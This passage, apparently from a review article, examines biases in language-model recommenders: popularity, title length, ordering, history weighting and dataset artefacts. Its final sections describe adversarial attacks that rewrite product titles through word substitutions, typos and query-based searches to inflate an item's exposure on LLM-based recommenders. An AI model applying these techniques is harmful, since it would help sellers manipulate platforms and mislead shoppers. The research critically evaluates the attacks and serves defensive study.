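Wang and colleagues trace the bias to how often tokens appear together in the training data. The task description appears with every target, and the beginning of a title always appears with the rest of it, but a given word from a user's history appears with a given target much less often. Their counts on the training set confirm these differences, and they argue that the model memorises the frequent pairings and neglects the rarer ones.

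However, a request for a toy appears with every toy in the catalogue, so their frequent co-occurrence doesn't favour any particular toy. The model can learn only the overall frequency of each title from the request, just as the constant b captured the overall frequency of toy A in the two-toy shop. Co-occurrence helps to explain why the model learns these frequencies early, but not why it would continue to fail to use a history that could lower the loss further.

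If the explanation is right, lowering the co-occurrence rate should also lower the attribution of the task description. One could test this, for example, by mixing many differently worded descriptions in one training set. The study's runs with other templates do not test it, because each run again paired one template with every target.

### Does the model notice the order of purchases?

A model may use every title in the history and still ignore the order in which the user bought the items. *Lost in Sequence* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who switched from buying Hosa Tech cables to buying security cameras. The recommendation from SASRec, a conventional neural network that predicts the next item from an ordered list of item numbers, reflected the change. A-LLMRec, a language-model recommender, suggested another Hosa Tech cable.

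To test this on whole datasets, they compared SASRec with four language-model recommenders built on the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. TALLRec reads only text. LLaRA also receives a vector for each item from a trained SASRec model. CoLLM and A-LLMRec receive a vector for the user as well. A-LLMRec leaves the language model's weights unchanged, while the other three fine-tune the model with LoRA.

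The researchers trained each model once on real histories and once on histories shuffled before training, and tested both versions on real histories. Each purchase in the prompts had a number and a date. The shuffling moved the items but not the numbers or dates, so the models trained on shuffled data saw a false but normal-looking chronology. The table shows how shuffling changed NDCG@10 when the models had to find the next purchase among 100 candidates.

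| Model | Scientific products | Electronics | CDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | −7.9% | −7.2% | −4.0% |
| TALLRec | −0.2% | −1.2% | −3.1% |
| LLaRA | +2.7% | +1.5% | +9.4% |
| CoLLM | +2.3% | +2.8% | −0.3% |
| A-LLMRec | +3.4% | −1.8% | −1.3% |

The results were similar when the language models had to write out one of 20 candidate titles. SASRec's Hit@1 fell by between 7.5% and 11.0%, while the changes for TALLRec, LLaRA and A-LLMRec ranged from −1.8% to +12.4%.

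The language-model recommenders clearly got little out of the true order. But SASRec, which is designed for sequences, also kept at least about nine-tenths of its score. Most of the useful information in these histories is in which items a user bought, so a recommender can ignore the order and still make good use of the history. LLaRA's gains on the CD data are also a reason to be somewhat cautious about the smaller differences. Kim and colleagues suspect that shuffling sometimes puts related items next to each other by chance, which a model could learn from.

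Two other tests gave the same result. When the researchers trained on real histories and shuffled only the test histories, SASRec's performance dropped markedly, while the language models' performance barely changed. They also compared the vector with which each model represents a user before and after shuffling that user's history. Depending on the dataset, the cosine similarity of the two vectors was between 0.65 and 0.75 for SASRec, 0.93 and 0.97 for TALLRec, and 0.86 and 0.89 for A-LLMRec. These similarities are harder to interpret than the changes in performance, because a model might also give two unrelated users similar vectors.

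### Did the untuned model know the order?

These results could mean that fine-tuning removes the model's sensitivity to order, or that the backbone had little to begin with. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, had already found the same weakness in GPT-3.5 used zero-shot. They asked it to rank 20 films or video games, one of which was the user's actual next choice. Shuffling the history hardly affected the ranking, but replacing it with randomly chosen items made the ranking worse. This suggests that the model used the items in the history but made little use of their order.

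Longer histories did not help either. When the history grew from 5 to 50 past items, the rankings got worse. The researchers suggest that the model treats all the items as equally important, so old choices drown out recent ones.

Adding a sentence to the prompt that named the most recent item raised NDCG@10 from 0.429 to 0.442 on films and from 0.506 to 0.535 on games. Another prompt turned the user's history into a worked example, with the earlier items as the question and the latest one as the answer, and reached 0.458 on films and 0.531 on games. Hou and colleagues conclude that such prompts trigger the model to perceive the order. A simpler explanation is that both prompts identify the last item, so the model no longer has to work it out from the list. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may handle ordered lists better.

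Kim and colleagues come closer to a before-and-after comparison. In one experiment they froze the weights of Llama 3.2 and trained only small added layers, using the same kind of prompt as LLaRA. Training on shuffled histories lowered this model's NDCG@10 by 2.3% to 2.6% on the three datasets in the table. It did not lower the score of LLaRA, whose weights were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may therefore have removed a slight sensitivity to order, but the difference is small compared with the unexplained gains in LLaRA's results.

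The frozen model could still represent order when the training required it. LLM-SRec, the researchers' own method, also trains the added layers to match SASRec's vector for each user, and the drop in performance from shuffling then rose to between 4.8% and 6.8% on the same datasets. The ordinary training objective apparently rewards using the order too little, which is also why the history was overlooked in the two-toy shop.

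### When the history overrides the request

*When History Misleads* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the user's history has too much influence, rather than too little as in context bias. For example, a user who once watched a video about braised pork ribs asks for a quick vegetarian dinner. Because of the video, the model ranks a three-hour beef stew higher and a chickpea pasta lower, although only the pasta fits the request.

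Their main dataset comes from the logs of a large content platform. Each prompt contains a request the user typed and the user's last 30 interactions, and the correct answer is the item the user clicked. Three-part codes derived from the items' content replace their titles, so the model answers by generating a code. The researchers fine-tuned several backbone models on these data and analysed Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) in detail.

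A quarter of the test requests explicitly named a category. For these, a rule-based program checked which items in the history and which of the ten recommendations fell outside that category. The program identified the category without using the correct answers or the model's output. The table covers the requests with enough labelled history items. Its last two columns give the share of recommendations that demonstrably fell outside the requested category after ordinary fine-tuning.

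| History items that break the request | Share of category requests | Violations, Llama | Violations, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Some, but under half | 8.6% | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Half to under 80% | 31.1% | 22.5% | 19.8% |
| 80% or more | 52.6% | 32.8% | 28.7% |

Recommendations conflicted with the request more often when the user's history conflicted with it more strongly. Yin and colleagues point out that this comparison is observational. A request unlike anything the user has done before may be hard to satisfy for other reasons, such as having few items in its category.

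Changing the training gives more direct evidence. The researchers continued training the same fine-tuned model variously with full histories, empty histories, and histories blanked half the time. The last row of the next table shows their method, AIMS. Each cell gives the Llama result and then the Gemma result, and "conflict" means that at least half of the labelled history items break the request. Hit@10 is in per cent, and changes are in percentage points relative to training with full histories.

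| Further training | Hit@10, all requests | Change, no conflict | Change, conflict | Violations, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full histories | 6.90 / 7.95 | n/a | n/a | 29.0% / 25.4% |
| No histories | 6.98 / 8.11 | −0.42 / −0.55 | +0.19 / +0.24 | 20.5% / 18.6% |
| Blanked half the time | 7.05 / 8.23 | −0.19 / −0.27 | +0.14 / +0.19 | 22.8% / 19.7% |
| AIMS | 7.22 / 8.61 | +0.08 / +0.12 | +0.56 / +0.87 | 21.6% / 18.3% |

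Removing the history lowered the violation rate on conflict requests by 8.5 percentage points for Llama and 6.8 for Gemma, so the history does override some requests. But even without histories, about a fifth of the models' recommendations for these requests fell outside the stated category. By this comparison, the history accounts for less than a third of the violations. The rest must have other causes, such as the models misinterpreting the request or the item codes.

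The models without histories were also slightly more accurate overall, so on balance, ordinary fine-tuning had not taught the models to benefit from the history. The history did help when it agreed with the request, but these cases make up only about 1% of the test set, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

Yin and colleagues also ran the cleaner test mentioned earlier, in which they replaced each user's history with another user's and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They matched the replacements on the category of the request, the length of the history and its rough mix of categories. On requests without conflict, the swap lowered Hit@10 by 0.25 points for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma. The models were therefore using information specific to each user, beyond the general kind of content the user likes.

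These findings are consistent with those on the Amazon data, where the task description is the same for everyone and only the history can distinguish one user from another. On the content platform, the request already includes much of what the user wants, so the history adds less and can more easily mislead the model. In both settings, the model has trouble giving the history the right weight in a particular case.

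### Influence is not the same as usefulness

Attribution scores are a poor guide to that weight, as another of the paper's experiments suggests. Yin and colleagues took 1,600 training requests and masked each of the 47,972 history events in turn. For each event they calculated its influence, meaning how much the model's distribution over the first part of the item code changed, and its utility:

utility = log P(correct item | request, full history) − log P(correct item | request, history with the event masked)

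An event has positive utility if it makes the correct item more likely. Influence and utility were almost uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.045 for Llama and 0.002 for Gemma. The most influential event in a history was no more reliably helpful than one picked at random. A training method that simply increases the influence of the history could therefore make the recommendations worse.

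Whether an event helps also depends on the request. Events switched between helping and hurting more often when the researchers replaced the request with a generic one than when they paraphrased it, by 17.1 percentage points for Llama and 4.7 for Gemma. So one cannot clean up a history for every request by deleting a fixed set of misleading events.

Deleting an event from the user's history seldom brings a missed item into the top ten, even when the event is chosen separately for each request. For requests on which the model had missed the correct item, the researchers found the deletion that raised that item's score most. Only 1.1% of the missed items for Llama and 1.5% for Gemma then entered the top ten. In 11.8% and 16.7% of cases, respectively, the deletion raised the score of a competing item near the top-ten cutoff by more than it raised the correct item's score.

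AIMS uses such deletions as training targets and leaves the history itself complete. It starts with training requests for which the correct item is already in the top ten. A frozen copy of the model measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct item minus that of the item in eleventh place. The method then deletes one history event at a time and looks for deletions that raise both the correct item's score and the margin. The largest margin found in this way becomes the target m*. If no deletion qualifies, m* is the original margin. During further training on the full history, the added loss is:

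max(0, m* − 0.01 − current margin)

Suppose the margin is 0.20 with the full history and 0.45 without the pork-ribs video. The added loss then pushes the model toward a margin of at least 0.44 with the full history. The added loss works only by lowering the competitor's score, because the ordinary loss already raises the correct item's score.

On category requests with a mixed history, the deletion that set the target removed an event that violated the request in 81% of cases for Llama and 84% for Gemma, compared with 64% and 67% expected from random deletion. AIMS reduced violations about as much as training without histories did, but the models still used the user's history: swapping in other users' histories lowered Hit@10 by 0.28 and 0.29 points. Over three training runs, AIMS raised Hit@10 by an average of 0.31 points for Llama and 0.63 for Gemma compared with ordinary further training,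 but it beat the best competing method by only about 0.1 points on each model.

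## Which other surface cues do these models pick up?

Context bias comes from the wording of the prompt and the beginning of the title. Other cues come from the items themselves, such as how many people have bought them and how long their titles are, or from how a website collected its data. Not all of these cues are shortcuts learned during narrow fine-tuning. A backbone may favour famous films before it is given any user's history, and a decoder may favour short titles regardless of what the model has learned.

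Some comparisons can separate these origins. Testing the same model before and after SFT shows what fine-tuning added, and changing the decoder while keeping the weights fixed shows what decoding contributes. If a model still recommends a group of items after those items are removed from the fine-tuning data, the backbone is the likely source. Few studies make all of these comparisons, so the source of a known bias is often unclear.

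### Popularity

A recommender should give popularity some weight, especially for a customer with no history. Popularity becomes a shortcut when the model gives it more weight than the purchases justify, or keeps relying on old sales figures after demand has changed.

Plain SFT doesn't reward this kind of exaggeration. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *SPRec* that minimising the SFT loss means matching the distribution of choices in the data, so the best possible model reproduces each item's popularity. *LLM Biases* (2026) describes one way training could still exaggerate it. Frequent tokens gain an early advantage in the model's internal representations, and attention then enlarges that advantage because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. A token whose score is higher by 2 gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight. The analysis covers a single attention head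 and a simplified training objective, so it doesn't show how large the amplification is in a working recommender.

Jiang, Bao and colleagues (*Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System*, 2024) fine-tuned LLaMA on film ratings from MovieLens 1M and on video game data from Steam. They used the 2023 grounding method and sorted the items into five equal-sized groups by popularity. The table gives DGU, which is again zero if each group's share of the recommendations matches its share of the users' histories.

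| Dataset | Model | DGU@1 | DGU@5 | DGU@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | SASRec | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| MovieLens 1M | Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.096 | 0.042 |
| Steam | SASRec | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| Steam | Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.159 | 0.199 | 0.305 |

On both datasets, the language model put items from the most popular fifth in first place far too often. This excess shrank in longer lists, and on Steam it reversed, so the high DGU@20 there reflects too few popular games. Jiang and colleagues attribute the change to the grounding step, which doesn't take popularity into account. When they used beam search instead, the imbalance grew in three of four comparisons, but not for popularity on Steam. The method that turns the model's output into a list can therefore change the size and even the direction of the bias.

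The comparison with SASRec does not show how much of the skew SFT added, because the two models differ in many other ways. Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of SFT better by comparing recommendations before and after training. They sampled 100 items from film and book datasets, sorted them into five popularity groups and trained a model to recommend them without any user history. SFT added only a slight skew towards the most popular group. This is the strongest evidence against the view that SFT greatly amplifies popularity. But without a history, popularity is the only useful information, so the test cannot show whether SFT lets popularity override a user's known tastes.

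In the same test, training on pairs of chosen and rejected items with DPO concentrated the recommendations almost entirely on the most popular group. Gao and colleagues derive the reason from the policy that minimises the DPO loss:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (p(y | x) / q(y | x))^(1/β)

Here π_ref is the model before DPO, p is how often item y is the chosen answer, q is how often it is the rejected one, and β controls how closely the new model must stay to π_ref. Developers usually draw rejected items at random from the catalogue, which makes q the same for every item. If one toy is four times as popular as another, DPO multiplies its probability relative to the other toy by 4² = 16 when β = 0.5, and by 4¹⁰, over a million, when β = 0.1. DPO resisted the "no answer" shortcut better than SFT did, but in recommendation, drawing rejected items at random makes popularity one of the easiest ways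 to tell chosen items from rejected ones.

A model can also favour a narrow set of items without reading any titles. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on Amazon beauty products represented by content-based codes. After SFT, the model's top recommendations for 15,750 test users covered 1,317 of the 7,819 products, while SASRec's covered 3,407.

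They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using SASRec's score for each generated product as the reward. The number of different products ranked first fell to 837. Overall Hit@10 barely changed, from 0.0851 to 0.0843, but for users whose correct product was of middling popularity, it fell by between 9% and 56% across the study's four combinations of dataset and item code.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each reward into the product's average score over many users and the current user's deviation from that average. The average is the same for everyone, like the constant b in the two-toy shop. When they trained the model on the average alone, it ranked only 32 different products first, and Hit@10 fell to 0.0318. Training on the deviations alone raised the number of products to 1,830, with a Hit@10 of 0.0813. So the part of the reward that ignores the user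 narrows the recommendations. That part is related to popularity but not identical to it. The experiment does not explain why the range was already narrow after SFT.

Other evidence on popularity bias is mixed. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning amplified this bias, but also reports that language-model recommenders have less of it than conventional ones. Both can be true if the backbone starts with little popularity bias. In *EchoTrace* (2026), A-LLMRec left the popularity gap unchanged or slightly smaller, perhaps because it recommended some items that don't exist. However, A-LLMRec does not fine-tune its language model, so this result provides little evidence about SFT.

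Some popularity bias is present without fine-tuning. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) prompted a language model for film recommendations and counted the 20% of films with the most ratings in MovieLens-20M as popular. When asked for a diverse list, the model mostly chose popular films from other genres. Asking it to include lesser-known films helped somewhat, but users with niche tastes still received too few of them.

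Jiang and colleagues also conclude that their fine-tuned model drew on knowledge from the backbone's pre-training. They removed five genres from the MovieLens training data, including comedy and documentary, and the model still occasionally recommended films from those genres, such as the comedy "The Mighty Ducks". The grounding step may have contributed to these recommendations, since it can select any film in the catalogue whose title resembles the generated text.

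### Title length and near-certain tokens

Beam search scores a title by the product of its token probabilities, so every uncertain token lowers the score. The titles in this table are invented.

| Title | Token probabilities | Product | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2 tokens | 0.05, 0.6 | 0.0300 | −1.75 |
| B, 4 tokens | 0.05, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.0108 | −1.13 |
| C, 8 tokens | 0.02, 0.6, then six of 0.99 | 0.0113 | −0.56 |

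The product puts A first. B starts with the same two probabilities but has two more uncertain tokens, which reduce its score by almost two-thirds. Text generators often compensate with length normalisation:

score(y) = (1/|y|^α) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, the score is the same kind of per-token average as Wang and colleagues' relevance score. C then ranks first, although the model assigns it less than half the probability of A, because C's last six tokens hardly change the product but raise the divisor from 2 to 8.

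In *Decoding Matters*, Bao and colleagues call such tokens "ghost tokens" and the resulting advantage "amplification bias". The average toy title in their Amazon data had 15.8 tokens, but only 4.5 without the ghost tokens, and the variance in length fell from 45.4 to 2.2. Because the remaining lengths were so similar, Bao and colleagues dropped length normalisation. This change alone raised Hit@10 on all six of their datasets, with gains ranging from 0.0001 on books (0.0308 to 0.0309) to 0.0159 on CDs (0.0956 to 0.1115).

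Removing length normalisation may bring back the preference for short titles. In *LBR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted items by title length into five groups, each accounting for an equal share of the correct test answers. Without normalisation, the recommendations concentrated on short titles, and with it they shifted towards long ones. Popularity does not seem to explain the preference, because short titles were not overrepresented among the training purchases.

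Multiplying probabilities does not have to penalise long titles, though. Suppose a catalogue contains only "Chess", "Toy Car" and "Toy Boat", and each is equally likely to be the next purchase. A well-calibrated model gives "Chess" a probability of 1/3 and "Toy" 2/3, then splits "Toy" equally between "Car" and "Boat", so every title gets 1/3. If the model gives "Chess" and "Toy" 1/2 each, the two longer titles get only 1/4 each. The preference for short titles therefore points to errors in the model's probabilities. These errors may come from training, even if changing the decoder can compensate for them.

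The decoder in *LBR* makes such a change by giving each token a weight of log₂ n, where n is the number of valid tokens at that step, and taking the weighted average of the log-probabilities. A token that is the only valid continuation gets a weight of zero, while one chosen from 54 valid tokens gets about 5.8. On the toy data, this raised NDCG@5 from 0.0123 to 0.0192 without changing the fine-tuning. Some of the gain may not be due to length, because the method also gives more influence to the steps at which the model chooses among many titles.

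Length also matters in the user's history, where Li, Yang and colleagues found that longer titles received more total attention and that removing them changed the prediction more. The architecture explains part of this, since an item with more tokens has more places to attract attention. But a longer title may also deserve more influence because it contains more information about the product. A correction they trained into the attention layers raised NDCG@5 on toys only slightly, from 0.0123 to 0.0130, so most of *LBR*'s improvement came from decoding.

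They also tried cutting or padding every title to four tokens. On toys, Hit@10 barely changed, from 0.0305 to 0.0307. On office products, NDCG@5 fell from 0.0105 to 0.0060, while Hit@10 rose slightly. The extra words in a long title may therefore help rank the right office product near the top, and a correction that suppresses them could make the ranking worse.

### Place in a list of candidates

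Some recommenders rank a list of candidates given in the prompt, as GPT-3.5 did in experiments by Hou and colleagues. Position bias means that the rank an item receives depends on where it appears in that list. *LBR* mentions position bias as a known bias of language-model recommenders but does not measure it, and *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* lists it among the biases that language models introduce.

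A simple test for position bias is to show the model the same 20 candidates in many random orders. A model without this bias would choose the first item listed about 5% of the time. A rate of 15% would show that position matters, but the test would also have to be run on the untuned backbone to tell whether the model learned this during fine-tuning.

The order of the candidates in the training data should affect whether the model learns to favour certain positions. If the developer shuffles the candidates, position does not predict the answer, so fine-tuning does not reward the model for favouring the top of the list. If the candidates stay in the order a faster system ranked them, the first ones are correct more often, and the model can learn to prefer them. That preference is useful as long as the same system supplies the list, because the order is informative, but it becomes a shortcut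 when the order changes. Models that judge one candidate per prompt or generate titles from the whole catalogue avoid this bias.

### Repeating what is already in the text

Language models also tend to copy from earlier text. Bao and colleagues found that, on all six datasets, a fine-tuned language model's recommendations were more similar to the titles in the user's history than SASRec's were. They attribute this to a copying mechanism that language models already have before fine-tuning. They advise reducing the tendency instead of eliminating it, because conventional models also recommend similar items and some users want more of the same.

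In conversational recommendation, where a system suggests films during a dialogue, systems could earn credit by repeating titles already mentioned. He, Steck and colleagues (2023) described this problem in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders*. The usual evaluation counted every film the human recommender mentioned as a correct answer, even if it had already come up. In one example, "Terminator" appeared early in the conversation and again in the sixth turn, where the recommender was only discussing it, so a system that repeated the title scored a hit.

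A trivial program that copied film titles from the conversation, starting with the most recent, beat most of the earlier systems. When He and colleagues counted only films not yet mentioned in the conversation, the systems had on average more than 60% fewer top-ranked hits. Repeated films made up more than 15% of the correct answers in INSPIRED, one of the two older datasets, so the drop was much larger than expected if the systems had found repeated and new films equally well.

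Scores fell sharply when the cue's advantage was removed, which is good evidence of a shortcut. However, the systems were older dialogue models, and only one of those named in the study was built on a pre-trained language model. Some repeated mentions may also have been real recommendations. He et al. removed the repetitions from both the training and the test data and retrained the systems. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, outperformed the retrained systems on all three of the study's datasets.

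### How MovieLens collected its ratings

The conversational systems failed once researchers changed the test, but some cues come from the process that produced both the training and the test data. In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023) examined this process on the film website behind the MovieLens datasets. A new user first distributes points among groups of films. The site then shows a personalised selection from a limited pool of mostly well-known films, and the user must rate 15 of them before using the full system. After that, the site's algorithms choose films from a much larger pool.

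The version of the site in use since late 2014 ranks these films by

0.9 × rank of predicted preference + 0.1 × rank of recent popularity

Both ranks run from 0 to 1, with 1 the highest. A film that many people have rated is therefore more likely to appear on the page and be rated again. So a model that exactly reproduces popularity in MovieLens partly reproduces how the site chooses which films to show, as well as what people like.

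The order of MovieLens ratings also reflects the website. Fan and colleagues analysed 4.2 million ratings from 2015 to 2018 and found that 49% of users had entered all of their ratings in a single day, and about 86% had finished within five days. These users were mostly recording films they had already seen, in an order shaped by what the site showed them. A model can therefore predict the next rating partly by learning how the MovieLens recommender works. This would raise its score on an ordinary test, because the test ratings come from the same site.

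Fan and colleagues conclude that algorithms that use the order of ratings do well on MovieLens mainly because of how the site collects those ratings. When they hid ratings from different stages of each user's sequence, accuracy fell most when the hidden ratings were closest to the one the model had to predict. This fits their explanation, but recent choices could be the most informative in an ordinary shop too, because tastes change. Shuffling the ratings also made prediction harder for these algorithms.

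Language-model recommenders may benefit less from this pattern, since those that Kim and colleagues tested on Amazon data made little use of the order of items. They could still learn which well-known films MovieLens shows to new users. The exact process differed between versions of the site, so these findings do not apply in detail to the older MovieLens 1M data that Jiang and colleagues used.

### Data the backbone may have memorised

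MovieLens and the Amazon reviews are public, so a backbone may have been pre-trained on parts of them. If it memorised ratings from the test users, the fine-tuned model could give the right answers without inferring anyone's preferences, which general knowledge about films would not allow. Cleaning the fine-tuning data would not prevent this, because the ratings would already be stored in the backbone.

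He and colleagues reduced the risk by testing on Reddit conversations from December 2022, after the September 2021 cutoff that OpenAI gave for GPT-4's training data. A later version of GPT-4 may have included some newer text. GPT-4's first recommendation was correct in 6.2% of cases on INSPIRED and 4.3% on ReDIAL, both older datasets, but only 2.2% on Reddit. The fine-tuned systems also did worse on Reddit, so this drop is not clear evidence that GPT-4 had memorised the older conversations. The Reddit data contain many more films and shorter conversations, which probably makes the task harder.

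GPT-4 still beat the fine-tuned systems on the Reddit conversations, so memorised dialogues are unlikely to explain its advantage there. Although these conversations were recent, the model may still have learned about older films in training, including how often people discussed them. He et al. list popularity bias as a limitation of the language models they tested, none of which they had fine-tuned for recommendation.

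## How far can altered text or an altered history shift the recommendations?

A seller can rewrite a toy's title at any time, but can't change how often the toy has sold. In several experiments, changing a few words of a title multiplied an item's exposure, though usually from a very low starting point.

### What the attacker tries to maximise

The attacker looks for a new title t′ that raises the item's average score over many users while staying close to the original title t:

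maximise (1/|U|) × Σᵤ score(u, t′), subject to similarity(t, t′) ≥ τ

U is the set of users, score(u, t′) is the recommender's output for user u when the item has the new title, and τ is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. Without the constraint, the attacker could copy a bestseller's title.

Because the average covers all users, the attacker gains most from text that raises the item's score for everyone. In the two-toy shop, this would mean shifting the constant b, which affects every user, in toy B's favour.

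An item's average score can rise without increasing its exposure. Suppose the last item on a user's 50-item list has a score of 0.30. Raising the target item's score from 0.05 to 0.20 leaves the list unchanged, while raising it from 0.28 to 0.31 puts the item on the list.

The attacker usually cannot see the model's weights but may be able to observe its output, which is enough for a query-based attack. The attacker hides or changes one word at a time to find the words that affect the score most, then tries replacements for them. The attacker discards any replacement that changes the meaning too much and, for each word, keeps the one that raises the score most, without needing to know why it works. Some attacks replace whole words with synonyms or with words that fit the context. Others add typos or stray punctuation, which a person can read past but which split a word into different tokens.

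### Tests on four recommenders

In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) were, as far as they knew, the first to attack language-model recommenders in this way. They used Amazon data on sports goods, beauty products and toys, and randomly chose 10% of the items in each category as targets.

RecFormer, one of their four models, represents an item as a sequence of words and can rank a whole catalogue, so its exposure figures are for top-50 lists. P5, TALLRec and CoLLM judged one candidate at a time, so the researchers measured each model's average predicted probability that a user would choose the item. The table shows the results of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones.

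| Model | Measure | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecFormer, zero-shot | Exposure | 0.28% → 1.55% | 0.46% → 2.84% | 0.44% → 2.23% |
| RecFormer, fine-tuned | Exposure | 0.26% → 1.07% | 0.43% → 1.89% | 0.43% → 1.73% |
| P5 | Probability | 0.351 → 0.428 | 0.082 → 0.250 | 0.261 → 0.525 |
| TALLRec | Probability | 0.040 → 0.109 | 0.057 → 0.172 | 0.555 → 0.710 |
| CoLLM | Probability | 0.578 → 0.656 | 0.225 → 0.387 | 0.384 → 0.576 |

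The first row gives the paper's headline figures. Changing an average of 3.4 words raised exposure from 0.00282 to 0.01547 on sports goods, and changing an average of 3.7 words raised it from 0.00458 to 0.02844 on beauty products. Over all three categories, TextFooler and three similar attacks raised exposure on this version of RecFormer by 183% to 520%. TextFooler also raised the exposure of news articles on a fine-tuned RecFormer from 0.7% to 4.6%.

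These increases are smaller in absolute terms. The average target in the sports category went from appearing in the top-50 lists of about 100 of the 35,598 users to appearing in those of about 550. The search was set to stop once an item's exposure rose by five percentage points, but the average rise for sports goods was only 1.3 points. If no target lost exposure, at most about a quarter of them can have reached the five-point rise.

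For the other three models, the predicted probabilities do not show whether the target would reach any user's shortlist. TALLRec was also a weak recommender here, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.58, not far above guessing. Changing the text could easily move its scores because it had learned little about these users' preferences.

Overall accuracy barely changed. On zero-shot RecFormer, TextFooler left NDCG@10 at 0.0078 on sports goods and lowered it from 0.0126 to 0.0122 on beauty products. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack is stealthy, since a platform that monitors only accuracy would not notice it. But one altered title can hardly affect an average over thousands of users, even if it helps the seller.

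The accuracy figures also suggest that the researchers measured exposure with one altered title at a time. If all 1,210 altered beauty titles had an exposure of 2.84% at once, they would fill about 34 places in an average list of 50, and accuracy would probably fall much further. The gains therefore do not show what would happen if many sellers used the attack and competed for the same 50 places in each list.

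Popular items gained more exposure than unpopular ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the 150 most popular items in each category with the 150 least popular. TextFooler raised exposure by 2.4 percentage points for popular beauty products and 1.5 for unpopular ones, and the gap was smaller for sports goods and toys. So the attack can strengthen popularity bias, although it also works for items with few sales.

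### Would a shopper notice?

One of the toys, "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park", was in the top 50 recommendations for 1.1% of users. Replacing "People" with "Inhabitants" raised this to 7.0%, and so did swapping two letters to make "ePople". Both changes damage the name of the product line, which a shopper would probably notice. In another example, "Smart Tablet" became "Canny Table", which describes a different product.

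Zhang and colleagues consider the altered titles acceptable or imperceptible to people, but they base this on automatic scores. One is perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily. TextFooler's titles for sports goods had a perplexity of 2,071, compared with 2,159 for the originals, which mainly shows that product titles are already odd text. Changing three or four words also alters a large part of a short title. In the tests on zero-shot RecFormer, TextFooler's titles scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share and equals 1 for identical texts.

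### Praise and marketing language did little

Zhang and colleagues also appended a few words such as "great", "best" or "love" to the titles. Their averages do not support their claim that even this simplest method can raise exposure to some extent. On zero-shot RecFormer, exposure fell by 14.4% for sports goods and 15.2% for beauty products, and changed by 0.0% for toys. On the fine-tuned version, it fell in all three categories. The largest gain for P5 or TALLRec in any category was 3.3%. Individual items could still benefit. Adding "good fantastic" to the Fun Park's title raised its exposure from 1.1% to 1.5%.

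Asking GPT-3.5 for a more attractive title gave mixed results. On zero-shot RecFormer, exposure rose by 3.9% for sports goods, 27.2% for beauty products and 24.7% for toys. On the fine-tuned version, it rose by 0.8% for sports goods but fell by 17.7% for beauty products and 8.6% for toys. Neither version simply ranks items higher for advertising language. The large gains came from testing many candidate titles on the model and keeping the best.

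This testing requires access that an ordinary seller does not have. On sports goods, TextFooler averaged 87.5 queries per item, and the researchers estimated exposure from a random 10% of users, or about 3,560 people. If one query means one candidate title, a single attack would require more than 300,000 recommendation lists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly querying a large commercial system would be difficult. A marketplace that tells sellers how often it displays their items would give them similar information, but more slowly and with more noise.

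### Fine-tuning made RecFormer harder to attack

Zhang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned RecFormer was harder to manipulate than the zero-shot version, which suggests that fine-tuning on narrow data is not the main source of this vulnerability. Final exposure was lower on the fine-tuned model in all 12 combinations of attack and category, although the difference for toys was negligible with one of the attacks. Most of the attacks also needed more queries. The fine-tuned model was also more accurate, with an NDCG@10 of 0.0302 on beauty products compared with 0.0126 for the zero-shot version.

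The paper's main results table does not name the version of RecFormer, but it must be the zero-shot one, because an appendix gives different figures labelled "fine-tuned". The comparison with fake accounts uses the fine-tuned model, and the test of a defence uses the same figures as the main table.

The "zero-shot" model here is RecFormer's published pre-trained checkpoint, not an ordinary language model, and the researchers do not say what data its developers trained it on. The comparison therefore shows the effect of further training on each shop category, but not whether the original language model would have been easier or harder to manipulate than the recommender built from it. It also covers only one model family, with one fine-tuned model per category.

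### An altered title may work on only one kind of model

A seller who cannot query the real recommender might optimise a title against a similar model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with RecFormer, TALLRec and CoLLM, taking titles that TextFooler had altered for one model and trying them on another. TALLRec and CoLLM both use LLaMA as their backbone. Titles optimised for TALLRec raised CoLLM's predicted probability by 6% to 26%, depending on the category, and titles optimised for CoLLM raised TALLRec's by 7% to 33%.

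Optimised titles did not transfer between RecFormer, which uses a different backbone (Longformer), and the other two models. Titles optimised for RecFormer slightly lowered the scores from the other two. Titles optimised for either of those cut exposure on RecFormer by more than a third in every category, and by as much as 72%. An altered title can therefore harm the seller if the platform uses a different model than the one it was optimised for. The results also suggest that the changes exploit how a particular model processes text rather than making the product more appealing in general.

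Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer requires a shared backbone. That is plausible, but TALLRec and CoLLM also use almost the same prompt and answer the same Yes/No question, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the backbone. A better test would vary the backbone and the prompt separately.

### Fake accounts had a weak effect in this test

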